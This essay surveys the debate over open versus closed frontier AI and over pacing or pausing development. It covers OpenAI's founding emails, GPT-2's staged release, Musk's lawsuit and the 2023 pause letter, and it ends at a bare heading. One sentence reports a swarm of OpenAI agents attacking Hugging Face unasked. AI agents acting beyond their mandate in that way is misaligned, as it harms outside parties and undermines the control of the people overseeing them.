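# Whether advanced AI should be widely distributed or halted, and how advocates' motives are judged

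## The positions, and the terms in which motives are argued about

Since 2015, companies, governments, researchers and campaigners have disagreed about who should be able to use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and how fast anyone should build it. The dispute centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the companies that train them. Some participants want developers to publish their models for anyone to download. Others want to limit the strongest models to approved users, or want governments to slow or stop development. Much of the argument is about motives, with participants accusing their opponents of seeking profit, power or attention, or of serving an ideology.

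Access to AI and the pace of its development are separate questions, though public debate often treats them as one. In July 2026 a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting downloadable models. Days later more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to slow AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) remarked that the same laboratories had just championed openness. The two positions are compatible, because a company can want everyone to have current models and also want the next ones to arrive later.

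### Who may have access

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and they hold nearly everything it has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and outsiders can use the model only through its service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and the training data. In practice, hardware limits who can run a large one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. Few individuals own a machine that could run the model, but many companies and governments own or can rent one.

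The signers of the open-weights letter argue that publishing model weights lets universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, keeps prices down through competition, and frees customers from depending on a single supplier. They also argue that openness improves security, because outsiders can find flaws in an open model, while a closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. They add that defenders against cyberattack need models as strong as the attackers'.

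The same signers concede that publication is irreversible. A company that runs a closed model can still publish it later, and in the meantime it can refuse a request, watch for misuse, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Those controls work because every request passes through the company's machines, so the company loses them once other people have copies of the weights. It can publish a repaired version, but anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old copy. Anyone with the weights can also train them further, which may remove the refusals that the developer built in. A government can later outlaw possession, but that does not get the copies back.

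Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees on the mechanism but draws a different conclusion. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, he proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker models exempt. He doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The letter's signers prefer protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits products that a maker can recall better than it suits released weights, because by the time a harm is demonstrated, it may be too late to act. But weights stolen from a closed model create the same problem, so keeping a model closed protects the public only as long as the developer's security holds.

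Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a writer on AI risk, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that no law can logically both let anyone publish any open model and address catastrophic risks. He reports that opponents of laws addressing such risks reply that a regulator could later move the thresholds to cover models the law at first left alone. How much this dispute matters depends on what open models can do. In a joint assessment cited by iProUP, British and American government evaluators scored Kimi K3 at 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, against an average of 76.2% for the leading closed American models. That gap left some room for error in July 2026, but there would be less if it narrowed.

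Under gated access, a developer keeps control of a model or capability by releasing it only to users it has approved. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has described something close to this. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's September 2026 call for slower frontier AI development, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

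The main objection to gates is that they shut some people out. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, warned in October 2026 of a society in which credentials and nationality decide which models a person may use. He thinks restricting what models can be used for is far less harmful than restricting who can use them. He therefore praised Moonshot for leaving advanced offensive cyber skills out of the training data of a later model, Kimi 3.1. A model without a dangerous skill is less useful to someone who wants to misuse it, although anyone with the weights and enough data and computing power might be able to train the skill back in.

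### How fast the frontier should move

Pacing means slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a temporary stop to training models above a stated level of capability or computing power. A ban prohibits a kind of AI, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. It usually targets superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

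Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Researchers can learn more from current models, he argues, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that AI has great benefits, that developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not develop it first.

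Buterin has gone further and proposed a "soft pause" that would cut AI computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years, as Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* (2025) reported. In November 2026 he backed a slower build-up of data centres, and *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) sets out his reasons. He argues that the delay would be short, because better algorithms will let today's data centres do within four years, and probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. He also argues that the world needs the time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological risks, and that slowing AI by a year would slow science by much less, because research depends on much besides AI. But if algorithms improve as quickly as the first argument assumes, a limit on hardware also holds back dangerous capabilities only briefly, and a government that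 wanted a longer delay would have to keep tightening the limit.

Others want longer delays. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Signers of the Statement on Superintelligence (2025) want it prohibited until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, gives an argument for not building superintelligence in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He claims that every other plan he knows of either ends with AI systems in charge or is at least as likely to fail.

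All of these proposals face the problem that one developer's pause does much less than a pause that all must observe. A company that stops training protects the public from its own next model and from nobody else's. Its rivals carry on and may take its customers and staff. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the standard name from game theory for this situation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two developers each value the possible outcomes like this:

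- 4 for racing while the other slows down
- 3 if both slow down
- 1 if both race
- 0 for slowing down while the other races

Racing earns each player one point more than not racing, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). Both therefore race and end with 1, although both would have had 3 if neither had raced.

An agreement helps only if someone can detect cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a developer racing in secret with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*. Cheating on a partner who complies then earns 4 − *pF* on average, so complying is the better choice once *pF* is greater than 1. Without inspection *p* is zero, and the penalty has no effect. This is why Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, on the model of the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. It is also why *Pacing the Frontier* asks for technical and governance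 tools to be developed before anyone uses them. It argues that the world does not yet have the means to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier.

The payoffs are open to dispute. A developer that expected racing alone to end in disaster for itself would value that outcome at less than 3, and would willingly slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. Public statements then have some effect even without enforcement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this kind of reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that it helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. For a developer with the payoffs listed above, such statements change nothing without enforcement.

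### The positions side by side

The table gives each position's answer to both questions. Several of them answer only one.

| Position | Who may have access? | How fast should the frontier move? | A current holder | Best reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted open release | Anyone, with no approval before release | No limit | Nvidia comes close, as a signer of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | Many independent users can inspect, repair and adapt a model that no single company controls. |
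| Open weights after safety testing | Anyone, once the model has passed | No limit beyond the time that tests take | Dario Amodei, for Anthropic | Tests can find a dangerous capability while the developer can still hold the model back. |
| Gated access | Users the developer has approved | No limit | Elon Musk, in part | The developer can cut off anyone who misuses the model. |
| Pacing | No fixed answer | More slowly, without a stop | Amodei | Safety researchers need time to learn from models that are now capable enough to study. |
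| Temporary pause | No fixed answer | A stop above a stated level, for a limited time | Vitalik Buterin, with his "soft pause" | A short delay costs science little and gives the world time to strengthen its defences. |
| Ban until conditions are met | Nobody, for the prohibited kind of AI | No development of that kind until the conditions hold | Signers of the Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody has a credible plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. |

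Nvidia fits the first row only approximately, because the letter's signers oppose "premature restrictions" rather than all rules. Amodei appears twice because he wants both safety tests, which govern release, and pacing, which governs development.

Buterin is the clearest example of someone who favours both open models and slower frontier development. He has long argued for "d/acc", his name for speeding up defensive technology first, and Unchained reports that he prefers a security-focused open-source movement to proprietary companies. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) counts open-source vaccines and medical imaging tools among the signs of progress.

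None of the main participants in 2026 advocates the opposite combination, closed and fast, as clearly as Buterin advocates his. The Trump administration comes closest. In July the White House considered banning Chinese open models from the United States, according to thezvi's *AI #178* (2026), and President Trump later rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). This evidence is partial, since the White House only considered the ban and was concerned with Chinese models, not openness in general. The combination is still coherent, because an official who fears that a rival state will copy American models has reason both to keep the weights closed and to move quickly.

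The two questions affect each other in practice. Published weights give every competitor a better starting point, which adds to the pressure on the leaders. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, has a similar effect even when the original is closed. Amodei believes it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

### Critics who reject both camps

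Another group of critics thinks the main problem is the harm AI companies already do and the power they already hold, which the argument over releasing or restraining powerful future systems misses. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the quarrel through the reaction to a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause. Researchers who study the social effects of AI objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from existing ones, such as biased decisions, mistreatment of workers, surveillance and environmental damage. The linguist Emily Bender argued that elites are drawn to worrying about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first.

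These critics raise a valid concern that neither column of the table covers. An employer can discriminate with an open model as easily as with a closed one, and a pause on new models leaves the old ones in use. People who fear a loss of control answer that attending only to present harms may be futile if that loss occurs. Bristow and colleagues trace the disagreement to a factual question, how likely developers are to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a target nobody had asked them to attack. That makes it harder to call misbehaving agents speculative, though the incident caused little damage and does not weaken the complaint about corporate power.

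Bristow and colleagues also warn against sorting everyone into two camps. Both groups they describe support regulation and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. Many participants belong to neither group, including open-source developers, security professionals, people in poorer countries, and accelerationists, who think AI should advance as fast as possible with little regulation.

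### Motives, and the words for them

The motives that opponents allege most often are money, power, ideology and attention.

Both sides are accused of having financial motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported accusations that Anthropic wanted to shield its closed models from competition, which Amodei denied. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of a stock-market listing. Fortune (2026) asked whether AI companies were sincere in defending the availability of Chinese models. Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, so it too has a commercial interest in the policy it supports.

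Some critics accuse advocates of seeking power over rules, institutions or whole countries. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Critics in the United States have complained that people who worry about extinction placed sympathizers in influential government posts.

On ideology, some critics trace the fear of extinction to a group of movements they call by the acronym TESCREAL, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Defenders reply that the label lumps distinct ideas together, and according to Bristow and colleagues, even critics who use it acknowledge that they don't know how many AI developers hold these beliefs. The charge of seeking attention is the pettiest of the four and perhaps the hardest to disprove. Dramatic warnings bring media companies an audience and can make the person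 giving them look important.

Four terms help sort such accusations. Regulatory capture means bending rules or regulators to serve the firms being regulated, often by keeping competitors out. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to the main domestic air routes from 1938 to 1978 and admitted no new major airline in that time. In AI, the charge is usually that large developers favour costly safety rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

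In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle used the name "Baptists and bootleggers" for a related pattern, a coalition in which moral campaigners and people who profit from a rule both support it. Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from those laws because legal sellers had to close for the day. The two groups need never meet. The bootlegger's profit does not show that the Baptist is insincere, nor does it settle whether alcohol should be sold on Sundays.

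A circumstantial ad hominem attacks a claim by pointing to the speaker's interests instead of addressing the reasons given. Suppose a landlord argues that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and a tenant replies, "You would say that, you own flats." The reply may be a reason to check the landlord's figures, but it has no bearing on whether rent control reduces supply. Bristow and colleagues likewise separate interests from truth when they report the view that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real.

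A costly signal is an act that is evidence of sincerity because someone who did not hold the professed belief would lose too much by it. A manufacturer who offers a ten-year guarantee loses little if the machines last and a great deal if they break, so the guarantee is better evidence of quality than an advertisement. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), accepts that for some of the company's decisions and denies it for others. A promise on its own is weaker evidence, whoever makes it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said soon after Amodei's first essay that his company would also admit embedded evaluators. Two rivals could both make that promise sincerely, or both make it because they lose little by making it, and outsiders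 will be better able to tell which when an evaluator reports something that delays a profitable release.

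## OpenAI's promise of openness and the staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders argued that AI would be safer in many hands than under one company's control. They meant Google, which had bought the British laboratory DeepMind the year before. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed building AI for individual empowerment, which he said seemed the safest version of the future. Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that OpenAI published or that came out in Musk's later lawsuit.

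Musk gave the public version of the argument in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy on the day of OpenAI's launch. He said that if everyone has AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest. Altman added that many AI systems would work to stop the occasional bad actor. This argument holds only if the systems are about equally capable and defenders can respond as fast as attackers, an assumption Dario Amodei now disputes for biology.

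The formal announcement promised less than the interviews suggested. OpenAI (2015) said that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents, but it did not commit to publishing everything. The announcement originally called for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". Conn (2015) reproduced that wording the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The copy on OpenAI's website now reads "as possible", without "safely". If someone removed the word deliberately, the change did not help OpenAI, because the word supports its later claim that it never promised to release everything.

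The announcement also said that funders had committed $1 billion. In November 2015, Musk had told Greg Brockman, another founder, that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit actually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

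### What the founders told one another

The founders planned from the start to withhold some work. Altman's June 2015 proposal included an ongoing discussion about which work to open-source, and Musk replied "Agree on all". In November, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The public announcement did not mention such a rule.

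On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his colleagues an email from a critic who thought open-sourcing AI was dangerous and cited *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the worry that if AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

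Sutskever added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI quoted the email in the text of its 2024 post, it stopped just before those words. They show that openness served OpenAI's interests when it was competing with Google for researchers, a benefit the announcement did not mention. The founders' belief in openness may still have been sincere, since a policy can be both right and useful for hiring.

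The public could have learned before 2024 that OpenAI's openness had limits. In March 2016 a fact-checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved it. By June, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as distributing the benefits of AI, whereas its founding announcement had described distributing AI itself. In April 2018 OpenAI predicted in its Charter, a public statement of principles, that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Musk had read the draft and replied "Sounds fine". A careful reader could therefore have known the policy by 2018, although someone who knew only OpenAI's name and the launch interviews would have misunderstood it.

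Competition gave OpenAI another reason to share less. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI could not match Google's spending. He argued that by continuing to publish, OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and run it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman and said Karpathy was "exactly right". In the Charter, released two months later, OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less.

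### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, analysed the same choice in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (*Global Policy*, 2017). He distinguished openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because a developer can share some and withhold others.

Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. Many people can use an idea without using it up, so free publication spreads existing methods faster and more cheaply than a monopolist would. A company that cannot keep its discoveries to itself has less reason to invest in research, but he did not think this outweighed the benefit.

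Bostrom's main long-term concern was that openness would make the race closer. A leading developer can adopt a safety measure that delays it and still finish first only if the delay is shorter than its lead. For example, a laboratory with a twelve-month lead could spend six months making its system safe and still win. If publishing its code and methods had cut that lead to three months, a rival that skipped the safety work would overtake it. Bostrom therefore thought that openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make it impossible to win the race while using any safety method that slows development or reduces performance. Openness about safety techniques and goals does not have this drawback, and he judged it likely to be good in both the short and the long term.

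He also saw long-term advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise a decisive technology, and it lets outsiders contribute to safety research. It may also bring advanced AI sooner, which is good for people alive now, who might otherwise die before they benefit, but matters much less to someone who gives equal weight to all future generations.

In his email, Sutskever worried about a reckless follower who copies the leader, whereas in the race Bostrom's paper describes, even a conscientious leader may skimp on safety because it has no time to spare. Bostrom's argument for secrecy works only if the leader would use its lead to work on safety, so outsiders have a legitimate reason to ask about the leader's motives.

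### GPT-2, February to November 2019

In 2019, GPT-2 became the first model that OpenAI withheld over concerns about misuse. It was a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, and it had learned from about eight million web pages. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, or parameters. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs that often read as though a person had written them.

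On 14 February OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* but released only a much smaller version. It withheld the largest version, citing "concerns about malicious applications", including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It then released larger versions in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to download | Other steps |
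|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI withholds the largest model, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI offers the larger versions to selected research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI publishes a report on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI publishes its final report |

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at Nvidia, said it was hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the result. Newspapers ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, a claim most researchers could not check. OpenAI had described the decision as an experiment and admitted it might not be the right one. It argued that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing dangerous work and that a delay would give them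 time to discuss such rules. It also acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the model.

OpenAI had a reason to want attention. On 11 March, less than a month after the GPT-2 announcement, it launched a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Five days before the launch, Altman told Musk that he was already discussing a further multi-billion-dollar investment. But Sutskever had argued for sharing less three years earlier, when OpenAI had no such model to promote, and the Charter had announced the policy ten months before GPT-2. Both motives may have been present. Withholding the model was weak evidence of sincerity in any case, because OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and so gave up no revenue, though it did lose goodwill among researchers.

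OpenAI's control over the technology did not last. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. They estimated that reproducing GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, described the remaining risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the largest model averaged 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's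 own detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

The absence of observed misuse does not show who was right in February. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare, and nobody ran the comparison that would distinguish these explanations. The Cornell figures do suggest that the final stage of the release added little risk beyond the stage before it.

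### Closed models, and open weights again in 2025

OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3, in 2020. It sold access through a service instead, saying that this would pay for research and let it cut off people who misused the model. In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training method, citing both safety and competition, a reason its Charter had not mentioned. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake.

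Altman changed course in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight reasoning model. He wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and that not all his colleagues agreed. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests, saying that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. To imitate an attacker, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and reported that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

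In July 2026 OpenAI also signed the letter against restricting open weights. It has kept its strongest models closed throughout. This is consistent with Sutskever's 2016 view that openness should decrease as capability rises, and it suits a company that earns its revenue from those models.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March 2023 he founded xAI and signed the open letter calling for a pause. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. In his first complaint, he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune (2024). He later accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by "stealing a charity".

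OpenAI replied by criticizing Musk's own motives. In its 2024 post, the company said that he had wanted full control or a merger with Tesla, told his colleagues they would fail, started a competitor, and then sued when OpenAI made progress without him. OpenAI could later also cite his unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled it, an offer it rejected in February 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

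The emails support part of each side's case. In 2017 the founders realised they would need far more computing power than donations were likely to buy, and they negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk did not object to profit in principle. Brockman reported in July that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". In September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI's timeline of the dispute says he demanded "absolute control", but his email was milder. In it he wrote that his control would "change quickly" and described a board of about sixteen on which he would have 25% of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman doubted he would give up control, and wrote to him on 20 September that the proposed structure could let him become a dictator over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds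 people at most valuable work.

Musk answered within ten minutes that they should either leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would not provide free funding for a start-up. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. These replies support Musk's case, since they suggest he paid for a nonprofit and Altman knew it. His complaint about Microsoft had a precedent in 2016, when he said a proposed deal requiring OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products made him feel nauseous. His complaint that OpenAI had become closed is weaker, because he approved that direction in 2016 and again in 2018.

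In the 20 September email, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions in the negotiation. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Brockman's personal journal came up at the trial. In a 2017 entry that became public before the trial, he had asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had taken the journal out of context.

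At the three-week trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had carried no conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the jury to consider whether Musk had sued in time. On 18 May its nine members decided unanimously, in about two hours, that he had not. The cut-off dates were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, depending on the claim, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and said that substantial evidence supported it.

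In March 2019 Altman emailed Musk the draft announcement of the capped-profit company. In his recorded response, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. Musk first called the change "a bait and switch" in October 2022, after learning that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion.

Because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, the court did not decide whether OpenAI broke a promise to him, whether its leaders enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Microsoft helped them. Musk called the outcome a technicality and said the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Neither description follows from the verdict, because a plaintiff can miss a deadline whatever his motives.

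Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal analysis in Chinese, describes the claims that remain in the case. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restrained competition, for instance by limiting investment in rivals and making exclusive arrangements for technology and computing power. In June the judge expressed doubts about these claims, citing fierce competition in AI, but asked for further argument. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business, which Musk and xAI denied in a filing on 10 August. The judge has also appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, whom MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) identifies as a senior federal judge in Alabama. Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal the May decision at once. By August the court had not granted it, and he had not filed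 a notice of appeal. The appeal that IBTimes Australia reported concerns a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

### What the private records add

Private messages can show whether someone held a belief before it became useful, which public statements seldom do. The email of January 2016 shows that Sutskever wanted OpenAI to share less years before it had a product to protect. Private messages can also contain reasons that people leave out in public. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. He also wrote there that OpenAI's duty should be to humanity. He evidently saw the nonprofit form as both an obligation and an advantage, so an accuser or a defender could mislead readers by quoting only half of the message.

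Private emails are also written for an audience. Most of these went to Musk, whose money OpenAI needed, and the parties to a lawsuit chose many of those that outsiders can now read. Some discussions were never written down. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising but said he would prefer not to put it in an email. Even Sutskever and Brockman, who had worked with Altman for almost two years, were unsure of his motives. In the email of 20 September 2017, they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

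## The 2023 pause letter and the statement on extinction

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all developers to temporarily stop training more powerful systems. In May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked human extinction from AI among the world's most serious dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement but not the letter. Critics alleged that both texts were motivated by self-interest.

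### The demand for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system "more powerful than GPT-4". It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to a pause quickly. Other AI research and the use of models already on the market could continue.

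The letter did not define "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the computation used in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold, but gave no figure. Anyone enforcing the pause would have needed one, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4.

The signers' main reason was that developers were racing to build systems that nobody, including the developers, could understand or reliably control. They asked whether society should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace people. They argued that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions. They also cited OpenAI's recent statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth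 of computing power, and they said that point had come.

During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. Systems that followed the rules were meant to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard to reach in six months. The institute conceded that the new regulators and laws it wanted would take longer, and hoped the pause would create the political will for them. It cited recombinant DNA research as a precedent. Scientists in that field halted some experiments in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. But they were mostly academics and had much less money at stake than AI companies did in 2023.

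Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, and the institute counted 27,565 by 5 May. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. After the letter leaked early, someone maliciously added the names of people who had not signed.

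No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A year later the institute acknowledged that companies had instead invested heavily in infrastructure for larger models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, thought the letter asked for too little and wanted the pause to be indefinite.

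The letter had more success in drawing attention. The institute reported that UNESCO had used it to urge governments to adopt ethical rules for AI faster, and that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The center's request came in the same week as the letter, and its president had signed the letter, so the letter may not have caused the request.

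### Why company heads signed the second text

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft among the signers. Meta's leaders did not sign.

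Unlike the letter, which would have required these companies to stop something, the statement asked nobody to do anything in particular. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that it aimed to make concern about the most severe risks easier to voice and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that the text was short so that people who disagreed about specifics could unite behind it, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

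The pause would also have restricted some companies much more than others. It would have constrained OpenAI first, while a company with weaker models could have kept training until it reached GPT-4's level. The few heads of AI companies who signed the letter included Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which was best known for an image generator, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a small laboratory. Neither company had a language model close to GPT-4, so the pause would have interrupted little of their work.

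Company heads may also have had honest objections. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think that six months without new models would achieve little. Altman's complaint about technical detail is an objection of this kind, as is Amodei's later argument that models in 2023 were too weak for a slowdown to teach researchers much. Their signatures on the statement are still weak evidence of sincerity, because signing gave up no revenue and committed them to nothing. Signing did carry some risk, since warning that their industry could cause extinction invites governments to regulate it.

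### The appeal to nuclear war and to experts

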